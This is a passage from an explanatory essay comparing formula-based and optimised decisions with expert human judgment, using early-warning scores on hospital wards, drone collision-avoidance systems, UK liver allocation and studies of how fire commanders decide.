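# Optimised decisions and human judgment in high-stakes operations

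## Two ways of reaching a decision

Hospitals, airlines, power companies and emergency services make many decisions in one of two ways. Sometimes they use a computer or printed chart to apply a fixed rule to a set of measurements and get a forecast or recommended action. Sometimes an experienced person looks at the situation and judges what to do. Researchers have compared the accuracy of the two since the 1920s, and engineers have long asked which jobs in a cockpit or control room a machine should do. Most operations now mix the two, so anyone comparing them must first say which part of the decision they mean.

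### One patient, two decisions

In an invented case, a woman is on an ordinary surgical ward in England two days after a bowel operation. She is awake and coherent, but her breathing is a little fast and her blood pressure a little low. The decision is whether to move her to intensive care or keep her on the ward.

The ward uses a points score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out how many points each measurement earns, from 0 in the healthy range to 3 at the extremes, with 2 more for any patient who needs extra oxygen. Her readings come out like this:

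| Measurement | Her reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | 0 |
| Systolic (upper) blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 88 | 0 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.9 °C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) requires the nurse to tell the medical team at once if a patient scores 5 or more, ask for an urgent assessment and repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills comes as an emergency. At 4, the patient needs new measurements only every four to six hours, unless the nurse who assesses her decides otherwise. If her pulse had been 91 instead of 88, she would have scored 5.

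Even for a score of 7, the chart's instruction is only to "consider" a transfer to intensive care. For the score alone to determine the decision, the hospital would need a cruder rule, such as transferring all patients who score 7 or above and no others, and under that rule this woman would not be transferred.

A nurse with twenty years on surgical wards could make the decision instead. She notices that the patient's feet are cold, that the patient has gone quiet since the morning, and that people don't usually look like this on the second day. She wants the patient in intensive care tonight. If a doctor asks why, she can name only some of her reasons. Such worry is common enough to have been studied. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* collects 170 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry and sorts them into ten groups. Most of the groups are things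 a nurse could point to, such as a change in breathing, agitation, pain or a recovery that is off its expected course. One group is the nurse's conviction that something is wrong, without a rationale.

Early warning systems in hospitals often let a nurse call for help because she is worried, even when the other markers show nothing (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025, *When Nurses Worry*). The Royal College of Physicians goes further and lets concern about a patient always override the score if the professional at the bedside thinks the patient needs more care. An override is an operator's decision to depart from what the model recommends, and an operator is whoever decides in the operation, whether nurse, pilot, controller or commander. A nurse who thinks the score is too low can raise the alarm herself, but one who thinks it is too high must refer the question to someone more senior.

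### Gathering, combining, choosing

Both versions of the case involved a person, since even in the formula version somebody had to count the breaths and decide that the patient was not confused. Comparing a formula with a person only makes sense once the decision is split into three steps: gathering information, combining it into a forecast, and choosing an action.

People and instruments already share the work of gathering information about a patient. A clip on the finger reads the oxygen saturation, but someone has to notice new confusion, which scores 3 points and can be subtle. Wireless sensors can take over more of the measuring. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* still recommends routine evaluations by nurses, because sensors cannot capture the subjective part of a nurse's observations. When deciding what to gather, the working group behind the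 ward score chose six measurements that hospitals were already taking. It left out urine output, which staff often do not have at a first assessment, and age, because it was not convinced that older patients needed an extra weighting.

Most of the older research is about how the evidence is combined. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of doing this. In the first, a person thinks over the evidence, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion "in the head". In the second, an equation, a table or a computer program turns the evidence into a forecast, and the same evidence always gives the same forecast. The ward score works in the second way. Adding up points also picks out patients whom a search for one alarming sign would miss, because a patient can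 score 12 without a single reading in the most extreme band.

Grove and Meehl distinguish the kind of data from the way they are combined, and argue that people confuse the two when they assume that only a human can handle non-numerical information. A clinician can form an impression from a page of test scores, and a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" if someone codes the word as a variable. Hospital researchers now use models to combine what staff notice on a larger scale. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* feeds a prediction model with signs of nurses' concern, taken from the way they use the record system, and *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* does something similar with the messages that clinicians send to one another's pagers.

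Choosing an action requires a forecast, but the forecast alone does not determine the choice. Grove and Meehl argue that nobody picks a treatment without some belief about how it will change the odds, and that doing nothing is also a choice. They are answering some clinicians who object to formulas because they want to change what happens to a patient and consider prediction irrelevant to that. Their answer seems right, but two patients with the same poor outlook may need opposite actions. One goes to intensive care, while the other is dying and on an end-of-life pathway, and her team may decide, after talking to her or her family, to stop recording the score. The decisions differ because of what each patient wants and what treatment could still achieve for her.

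Systems also differ in who makes the choice. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) distinguishes systems whose output acts directly, as in algorithmic trading, perhaps with a person standing by for abnormal events, from systems that advise a person. He adds that the person can contribute only if she has some information besides the machine's output, which organisations can easily overlook. The nurse who feels a cold foot has such information, unlike a clerk who sees only the score.

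Engineers divide the work in much the same way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It offers the list as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The fourth function comes after the decision itself.

The choice between human and algorithm therefore usually has to be made separately for each step, and the answers can differ. This does not settle the disagreement, though. Grove and Meehl are impatient with the reply that sensible people "use both". If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. A ward is in the same position when the score is 4 but the nurse is frightened.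 However the two judgments are combined, a person or a rule has to decide the final forecast.

Meyer argues that an algorithmic aid depends on human decisions throughout, from whether to build it, to which data and method to use, to what to do with the results. The ward score supports his argument. The working group looked at the weights in other scores and adjusted them based on its members' clinical opinion. For patients with a type of lung failure that makes too much oxygen dangerous, a clinician has to decide whether to switch to a different oxygen scale, so human judgment selects the formula before it runs. Under additional guidance from the Royal College of Physicians, clinicians write down an individual trigger score for a patient who has deteriorated. The score is still a formula, because once the weights and cut-off are set, the arithmetic is the same for everyone on the ward at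 any hour.

### The terms

A **statistical model** is a mathematical description, fitted to past cases, of how some quantities relate to others. It can be used to estimate a quantity or a probability for a new case. The early warning score in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) is a statistical model that a computer learned from data by building many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The points score on the ward was developed partly from data analysis and partly from a committee's judgment. Both give **mechanical prediction**, a forecast reached by applying a fixed formula or algorithm to the data, regardless of where its weights came from.

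An **optimised decision** is an action chosen because it scores best on a stated objective, given a model of the situation and a set of constraints. The **objective** is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and a **constraint** is a limit that any acceptable action must respect. **Optimisation** is the search for the best-scoring action among those available. Suppose five patients might benefit from intensive care and the unit has two free beds. The objective could be the expected number of survivors, and the constraint is the two beds. A program would compare the ten possible pairs of patients and pick the pair that gives the highest expected number of survivors.

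The ward score only partly meets that standard. Its designers knew that a low cut-off would overwhelm the response teams and a high one would fail to identify some patients in time to help them. They balanced these risks by checking how often different cut-offs would raise an alert and how well the score predicted death in hospital, and through much discussion. An optimised cut-off would need an explicit trade-off, such as how many needless calls are acceptable to avoid missing one patient.

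**Human judgment** is a conclusion or choice that a person reaches without applying a fixed formula. Older studies call it clinical or holistic judgment. It is not guesswork, and it can draw on numbers, such as those in a patient's chart. One well-known form is the recognition-primed decision, in which an experienced person recognises the type of situation, imagines carrying out the first plausible action, and adopts it if it seems likely to work.

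A **language model** is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It fits neither way of reaching a decision neatly. Although it works entirely by computation, it can read a nurse's free-text notes and write out reasons in ordinary prose. It can also give different answers to the same question, so in normal use it may lack the exact repeatability that Grove and Meehl use to identify a mechanical procedure.

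### What makes the stakes high

An operation is high-stakes when a wrong decision can do severe or irreversible harm, time is short, some relevant information is missing, and somebody has to answer for the result. The case of the woman on the ward meets all four conditions. She may have an infection that could kill her. The additional guidance from the Royal College of Physicians calls for an assessment within 30 minutes and, if she does not improve, a senior review within 60. Nobody yet knows what is wrong with her. Under the guidance, staff should also record when they called for help, when it came and how senior the responder was, so that they can explain afterwards what they did.

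A pilot with an engine warning, a controller watching a power grid lose frequency and a fire commander with a crew inside a building all have to make grave decisions quickly and answer for them. A parole board also makes grave decisions and answers for them, but it can usually adjourn. This difference matters because parole and university admission feature prominently in the older comparisons of formulas with experts, and findings about a committee reviewing a file may not apply to a nurse who has a few minutes to decide.

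### Three claims

People who set experienced operators against models tend to make three claims, and to slide from one to another without noticing.

The mildest claim is that one way of reaching a decision is more accurate than the other, in that it forecasts or chooses better over many cases. In principle, this can be settled by counting, once everyone agrees on what a good outcome is.

Another claim is that the two ways differ in what they can take into account. The nurse felt a cold foot, which the score does not include. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* observes that the score also omits age, frailty and laboratory results. A machine can in turn use information that a nurse cannot, because it can follow every pulse on the ward all night.

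The most ambitious claim is that human judgment and optimised decisions differ in kind, meaning that one has something the other lacks altogether and could not gain by improving what it already has. If they differed only in degree, both would have the same property in different amounts, and enough improvement could close the gap. For example, a poor thermometer can be made as accurate as a good one, but greater accuracy would not give a thermometer a patient's fever.

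The cold foot seems to be a difference in degree, since the score could take it into account if the chart had a box for it. The nurse's unexplained conviction is harder to classify. Perhaps twenty years of patients have left her with something like a set of weights that she cannot put into words. Grove and Meehl write of a "subjective equation" in each practitioner's head, and if that phrase is literally right, she and the score are both calculating, one better than the other. But her conviction may instead depend on understanding what is happening to this patient, or on caring what becomes of her. If a formula does not understand or care at all, the difference is one of kind.

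Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. One procedure may be far more accurate than another while differing from it only in degree, and two procedures that differ in kind might give the same answer every time. The claim also depends on which machine is meant. A seven-line points score plausibly lacks something a nurse has, but it is much harder to show that every possible machine must lack it. The claim might also hold for only some steps of a decision. Combining readings into a forecast could be the same sort of work whether a person or a machine does it, while choosing what to do with a frightened woman, and being accountable for that choice, could be something only a person does.

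## How an optimised decision is made

Before a chart or computer can produce an optimised decision, people have to supply four things: an estimate of how likely each outcome is, a number for how good or bad each outcome would be, the limits the action must stay within, and a way of searching for the best action within those limits. The probabilities can come from past data, but somebody has to choose the numbers for how good or bad the outcomes are, and many disputes about optimised decisions are about that choice.

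### From a forecast to an alarm

Suppose a statistical model gives the woman on the surgical ward a 3% chance of collapsing within the next day. This means, roughly, that three in every hundred past patients with readings and histories like hers collapsed within a day. That figure alone doesn't settle whether the nurse should call the doctor. Somebody also has to decide how bad it would be to call a doctor to a patient who would have been fine, and how bad it would be to leave alone a patient who then collapses.

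The standard way to combine the forecast with the costs is to calculate expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. For each action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the operator takes action a, and U(s) is its utility. The sign Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". The optimised decision is the action with the highest total among those the constraints allow. Engineers often use costs instead of utilities and look for the lowest total, which is equivalent. When nobody can supply the probabilities, decision theorists use other rules, such as picking the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

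With an alarm there are only two actions, so the rule becomes very simple. Let p be the probability that the patient will collapse. Count a correct alarm and a correct silence as costing nothing. If the ward raises the alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C(miss). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

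(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

Moving everything with a p in it to the right-hand side gives C(false alarm) < p × (C(false alarm) + C(miss)). So the ward should raise the alarm whenever p is above a threshold, p*, where

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a false alarm can count as 1. Suppose one hospital thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and another thinks it is 10 times as bad. For the patient at 3%, the sums look like this:

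| | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of silence | 0.03 × 50 = 1.50 | 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 |
| Expected cost of an alarm | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 |
| Threshold p* | 1/51, about 2% | 1/11, about 9% |
| Cheaper action | raise the alarm | stay silent |

The two hospitals have the same patient, data and forecast, but they act in opposite ways because they disagree about how many wasted calls are worth accepting to catch one collapse. A better model wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because they already agree on the forecast. The formula includes somebody's choice about this tradeoff, whether a committee of doctors made it or a programmer left a default setting alone.

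The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio that a threshold implies. A ward that raises the alarm at 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has written that number down. The designers of the ward score didn't state a ratio, but anyone with the right records could work it out from their cut-offs. If, say, 1% of patients with a score of exactly 5 went on to collapse, sending a doctor to all of them would make sense only if a miss were at least 99 times as bad as a wasted visit.

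The harm from a miss is how much worse off the patient is than if the ward had caught the problem, so it depends on how well treatment works. If doctors can prevent only half the harm of a collapse, a ratio of 50 becomes 25, the threshold rises to 3.8%, and the ward no longer calls anyone for the patient at 3%. The probabilities must also be well calibrated, meaning events given a 3% chance should happen about 3% of the time. If patients with that forecast actually collapse 1% of the time, even the hospital with the 50-to-1 ratio is calling doctors too often by its own standard.

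### Limits, and the search for the best action

The 2% threshold assumes that the ward can raise any number of alarms. Suppose ten patients are above it tonight, but the response team can visit only four. If a miss is equally bad for all of them, the team should visit the four with the highest probabilities. If the fourth is at 8% and the fifth just below, the ward is in effect using a threshold of about 8%, which would be the right threshold if a miss were only 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital's view of how much worse a miss is has not changed, but the size of the team has affected the decision more than that view has. If the hospital debated the ratio at length without considering staffing, much of that time was wasted.

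Some constraints are physical, like the number of beds. Others let people add something the model lacks. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study this second kind, using a petrol station as an example. A pricing program recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager knows that a nearby station charges $4.80 and caps the price at $5.00. They show mathematically that such a cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps improving as data accumulate and the manager's rule does not. It can help when the algorithm has no information about competitors, assumes the wrong shape for demand, or has errors in its data. Their detailed results are for a simple algorithm, linear regression, and the stakes are profits, so they don't show how often a cap would help in a hospital. They do show that a crude human limit can improve an algorithm's decision even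 when the human alone would decide worse.

Once the objective and constraints are in place, a program has to find the best action. Choosing two patients out of five for intensive care means comparing ten pairs, but choosing 20 out of 100 means comparing more than 10^20 groups, far too many to list. If the benefits add up and each patient takes one bed, the program can rank the patients by benefit and take the top 20. Ranking can fail when the choices affect one another, such as when two patients need the same machine or an infection prevents two others from sharing a room. Programmers then need cleverer search methods, or they simplify the problem until a computer can solve it. If they simplify it, the answer is optimal for the simplified problem, and how good it is for the real one depends on what they left out.

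### Prediction and judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction from judgment in a way that fits the alarm well. They define prediction as using information you have to produce information you don't have, such as whether a patient will collapse. They define judgment as working out what each outcome is worth, and so what you would want to do in each situation. Judgment in this sense is narrower than human judgment in general. A nurse who expects a collapse because the patient's feet are cold is using human judgment, but in the economists' terms she is making a prediction.

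Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Agrawal and his co-authors in which an AI system can predict the state of the world accurately, but the person still has to learn her own utility function. In that model, better prediction generally complements human effort, though it can sometimes substitute for it.

The ward alarm shows roughly how both could happen. The two hospitals disagree only about patients whose probability is between 2% and 9%. Both would ignore a patient at 0.5% and call a doctor for one at 30%. As a model improves, it gives more patients a probability close to 0 or 100%, so fewer fall in the disputed range and the cost ratio matters less. But a better model might also distinguish between patients who need fluids, those who need surgery and those who will die whatever anyone does. The ward would then need more judgment, because it would have to weigh outcomes it had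 never needed to compare.

Data alone cannot set the cost ratio. Researchers could look at when experienced doctors called for help and work out what ratio would explain their choices, but the result would describe how those doctors behaved, including on nights when they were overworked or mistaken. Somebody would still have to decide that the hospital should copy them.

### Decisions in sequence

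An alarm on a ward involves something close to a single decision, but avoiding a mid-air collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A pilot who waits ten seconds may find that the danger has passed, or that only a violent manoeuvre will work.

The ACAS X family of systems treats aircraft collision avoidance as an optimisation problem. ACAS Xa is for aircraft with pilots on board, and ACAS Xu is for drones that a pilot flies from the ground. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) explain that the part of ACAS Xu that works out the advice is based on a partially observable Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a situation that changes step by step. It lists the possible states (here, where the aircraft are and how fast they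 are moving), the possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty at each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. "Partially observable" means that the system has only sensor readings with errors in them, not the true state.

The designers solve it with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. In terms of costs, the calculation is

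Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The total cost of taking action a in state s is the immediate cost, C(s, a), plus the expected future cost, assuming the best available action a′ in each next state s′. A common shortcut for handling sensor errors is to solve the problem as if the true state were known, then average each action's total cost over the states the aircraft might be in.

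In an invented example, two aircraft may be on a collision course, and one of them can turn at either of two moments. A turn has a cost of 5 and a collision has a cost of 1,000. The calculation starts with the later moment. If the aircraft are still on course to collide, turning leaves a 2% chance of a collision, for an expected cost of 5 + 20 = 25, while doing nothing leaves a 30% chance, for an expected cost of 300. The best choice at that point is therefore to turn. At the earlier moment, turning leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision, for an expected cost of 5 + 1 = 6. If the pilot waits, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft will drift clear and a 20% chance of facing the later decision, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 25 = 5, so waiting is slightly better.

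If the designers set the penalty for a collision at 2,000 instead, the penalty is 45 for the later turn, 9 for waiting and 7 for turning at once. The pilot should then turn immediately, even though the aircraft and the probabilities are the same as before.

The designers of ACAS X face a version of this choice. According to Stroeve and colleagues, they run large numbers of simulated encounters, measure results such as the number of alerts and the likelihood of a near collision, and use these to tune the reward function. In effect, they can adjust the penalties until they find the system's behaviour acceptable, rather than decide directly how many needless turns a collision is worth. That seems sensible, since people are probably better at recognising too many alerts than at assigning a penalty to one. But what counts as acceptable is still somebody's judgment, and the resulting penalties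 aren't independent evidence of what anyone values.

The designers also had to simplify the problem by dividing continuous quantities such as distance and speed into a grid, so that the number of states would be finite. Even then they considered the full three-dimensional problem impossible to solve, so they built separate models for vertical and horizontal advice. Each gives an optimised answer in its own plane, but no calculation finds the best combination of a climb and a turn. ACAS Xu's guidance on keeping a safe distance also doesn't coordinate between nearby aircraft. It projects the drones' positions and movements forward, and its inputs don't include where they are going.

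The missing route affects the outcome of some encounters. Stroeve and colleagues simulated two drones at the same height and speed on crossing courses, with only one pilot giving way. Following ACAS Xu's guidance, that pilot turns left about 100 seconds before the drones would have collided. He turns back towards his course as soon as the guidance allows, gets the same warning and turns away again. When the courses cross at 45 degrees, his drone never gets past the other and ends up flying parallel to it. With a rival system that uses both drones' planned routes, his drone turns right about a minute earlier, passes behind the other and continues to its destination.

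In earlier simulations of such encounters, which included sensor errors and delays, the drones came closer than the required separation in 25% of runs with ACAS Xu and in none with the rival system. The average detour with ACAS Xu was nine times as long as with the rival. These results need some caution because Stroeve's institute developed the rival system, and the simulated pilots in the crossing examples always turned to the nearest permitted heading, which a sensible human might not do. The tests also covered guidance for keeping well apart, not the last-resort instructions for avoiding a crash.

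The model of the pilot is another simplification. Designers have to assume how quickly and how strongly the pilot will respond in order to calculate what will happen after a warning. In trials of an early version of ACAS Xu, the people at the controls took about 17 seconds on average to respond, including time spent talking to air traffic control. Stroeve and colleagues cite simulations of ordinary aircraft in which differences between pilots mattered more than the difference between ACAS Xa and the older system it is meant to replace. They conclude that uncertainty about what pilots will do may make ACAS Xu's guidance suboptimal. A plan optimised for a pilot who responds instantly may be poor for one who first has to ask permission. Air traffic controllers also have their own reactions to advice from a computer.

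### When the objective was applied in training

The designers of ACAS X calculate its values in advance and store them in tables, and the system looks up the relevant ones during flight. Still, each value is the solution to a stated problem, so an engineer can trace it back to particular penalties and probabilities and check it.

Some decisions come instead from a learned policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries out actions, receives a reward when they go well, and adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely. The reward serves as the objective during training. Afterwards, the network turns a situation into an action directly, without listing the alternatives or calculating the reward each would bring. Its choice may be very close to the highest-scoring one in situations like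 those in training, but there is no such assurance in unfamiliar ones. An engineer who wants to know how the network trades off a delay against a collision has to test it, because the network doesn't store that trade-off as a separate entry that can be looked up.

With language models, the training objective is even further from the decision. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, for example to give answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. None of this training uses a list of how bad each outcome would be for the patients on a particular ward. If a nurse describes the woman with the cold feet and asks whether to call the doctor, the model produces a reply piece by piece, using internal numbers that were set during training. The advice may be excellent, but the model did not reach it by scoring the available actions against the hospital's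 objective.

A nurse could ask the model to estimate the probabilities and calculate the expected costs, and it might do that correctly. But it would be using costs that she supplied or that seemed plausible from its training, and its final advice wouldn't necessarily follow from its arithmetic. A hospital that wants an optimised decision can have the language model extract the relevant facts from the notes, then use a separate formula with stated costs to make the choice. Some systems mix the approaches, like chess programs that use a trained network to judge positions and search through possible moves during the game. So whether a decision is optimised depends on how the whole system reaches it, not just on whether it includes a neural network.

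### A score for allocating livers

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used an explicit objective to decide who is offered a donated liver. There are never enough livers for everyone who needs one. When the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* came out, about 700 people were waiting, and 69 had died the year before without getting one. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the allocation, says in its *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

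NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines a patient's Transplant Benefit Score as how long the patient is predicted to survive with the liver on offer, minus how long they are predicted to survive without a transplant. The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and the size of any tumour, and 6 about the donor. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes the scheme as the first its authors know of to offer organs based on predicted benefit.

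Other rules constrain the ranking. The most urgent patients come first, under separate rules. The score ranks only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight, and blood groups have an order of priority. For about one liver in ten, chosen at random, the computer instead uses a separate list of patients with less common conditions, ranked by waiting time. If two scores are equal to five decimal places, the patient with the lower registration number goes first. The patient's surgeon can still refuse the liver. The scheme covers livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, whose doctors choose the patient. Unlike ACAS X, the ranking doesn't consider later events, because it treats each liver as a separate decision and ignores which livers might be offered next week.

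The important detail is the time horizon. The score counts survival over five years, so a patient who would live for another 30 years after a transplant gets no credit for the last 25. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, calculated scores for 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit who were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. These are the median results for the older and younger groups:

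| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Both groups' predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826 days, so their scores for that part are nearly the same. Almost all of the difference comes from the prediction that younger patients will survive longer without a transplant. The older group's total score is nearly twice as high, although the two groups are equally ill on the UK's standard measure.

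An invented example shows the effect of the cut-off. Without a transplant, an older patient would live for 0.7 years and a younger one for 2.4. With a transplant, they would live for 12 and 30 years. If only the first five years count, the older patient gains 4.3 years and the younger one 2.6, so the older patient gets the liver. Over their whole lives, the gains are 11.3 and 27.6 years, so the younger patient gets it. A five-year count can therefore favour the patient who would gain fewer years of life, even though the stated aim was to gain more.

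Attia and colleagues also found that some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list, with a UKELD score below 49. Many younger patients would need a UKELD score above 60, which means being extremely ill. The American and continental European schemes in the comparison did not prioritise by age. The study models scores using partly synthetic data, so it doesn't directly show who received a liver. But the BBC reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues go further and write that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. They use the scheme as a case study in a wider argument that institutions should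 often reject predictive algorithms for decisions about people.

The evidence on cancer patients is less direct. The score ranks people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, together with people who have chronic liver disease. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, criticised the score for implausible results and called for more transparency. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses American data, found that patients with cancer gained from a transplant, but patients without it were likely to gain more because their livers were working less well. On that evidence, a score that maximises years gained will often put a cancer patient lower on the list. The paper presents this as a reason to use benefit scores, because giving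 a liver to someone with less to gain means fewer years of life gained overall.

The scheme has a serious defence. Before it began, planners simulated several ways of allocating livers, including by need and by the expected result of the transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life in the simulation. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the list fell and survival after transplants was no worse. Attia and colleagues themselves note that death rates became equal across age groups after the change. If older patients had been dying more often while they waited, moving livers towards them was reasonable, and a lifetime count might have reversed that.

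Results over a longer period are less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, with data up to September 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in different years of the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the formula's effect. The scheme may have helped in some years, but the figures don't show a large and lasting fall in deaths.

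Critics of the score have two separate complaints. The first is that its predictions may be wrong. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted them, a problem statisticians can work on with better data. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero. The second complaint is about the objective, which covers only the next five years. Better data won't fix this, because even a perfect forecast would leave out later years.

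Besides later years, the objective left out patients' quality of life while they waited. Someone who was exhausted and unable to work for three years counted as having survived for three years. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, reports that patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in people's twenties or thirties, described their time on the waiting list as "years lost". Doctors could partly make up for this omission with the livers that centres allocate themselves, which PSC Support calls a lifeline for some of its patients.

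NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. In April, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of charities asked it to have the algorithm peer reviewed and to publish the calculation openly. By September, according to PSC Support's statement, the draft recommendations included a score based on need that measures quality of life as well as the risk of death, an end to using age as an unadjusted input, a way for patients to appeal, and a tool for calculating scores. The new objective would include something that matters to patients, but quality of life is harder to measure than survival, and PSC Support accepts that nobody yet has a properly tested way to measure it for this purpose.

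The review committee had finished by the end of the year. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the work would move into an implementation phase under Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2024 study on age, and Lisa Mumford. The scheme had a plan to replace its formula but was still using the old one at the start of 2026. The policy that took effect in October 2025 ranks most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which still includes age as an input. PSC Support had reason to worry about the timetable, since some earlier changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after they were agreed.

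## How experienced operators decide

The liver scheme compares every eligible patient on one scale before anyone gets an offer, but a fire commander often has less than a minute to choose what to do. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to learn how commanders decide so quickly. The US Army paid for the work because it wanted to develop computer aids for officers. Klein's team doubted that a commander had time to consider a long list of options. They guessed that he would pick two and compare them, which they thought was a radical hypothesis, but they found that commanders usually did not compare even two.

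### What fire commanders reported

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers from American fire departments. They averaged 23 years of experience, and none had less than 12. Each interview covered an incident that had tested the officer as a commander. He first told the whole story in his own way. The interviewers then built a timeline with him and went back through it, asking what he had seen, heard and thought at each moment and what else he could have done. From 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, they identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently.

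The officers hardly ever described choosing between options. Klein and colleagues sorted the decision points like this, with one very unusual fire counted separately:

| How the officer settled it | Other incidents | Pumping station fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 |
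| **Total** | **134** | **22** | **156** |

Recognition accounts for 81% of the decision points and comparison for 12%. The officers estimated that 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. Even when they compared options, they usually based the choice on a single consideration. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what was left of the stair frame or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

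The pumping station fire went very differently. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. The crews came from six small towns and had never seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took a third day off to plan. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before and saw at once what was needed. Without a familiar type of fire to recognise, the chiefs did roughly what a decision theory textbook recommends, listing options and arguing over their advantages, and they did it badly. But they were also deciding in groups and over hours, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason they deliberated more.

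The 81% figure depends on what counts as a decision. Often the officer couldn't think of an alternative to what he had done. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have tried, or suggested something themselves, and counted a decision point if this produced at least two options. A stricter team would have counted fewer decision points and might have found a larger share of comparisons. But the interviewers probed for rules and comparisons first, and they had chosen difficult incidents, both of which should have made comparisons easier to find. The finding that commanders seldom compare options is therefore more secure than the exact percentage.

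### The recognition-primed decision, step by step

Klein and colleagues built a model from these interviews, which they named the recognition-primed decision. It works like this:

1. The operator notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof.
2. She recognises the situation as one of a type she knows, which tells her what she can reasonably hope to achieve.
3. The type gives her expectations about what should happen next.
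4. It also suggests an action, usually the most typical one for that type.
5. She imagines carrying out the action here, with these people and this building.
6. If it seems to work, she does it. If it has a flaw, she modifies it. If she can't fix the flaw, she rejects the action and tries the next one that comes to mind.

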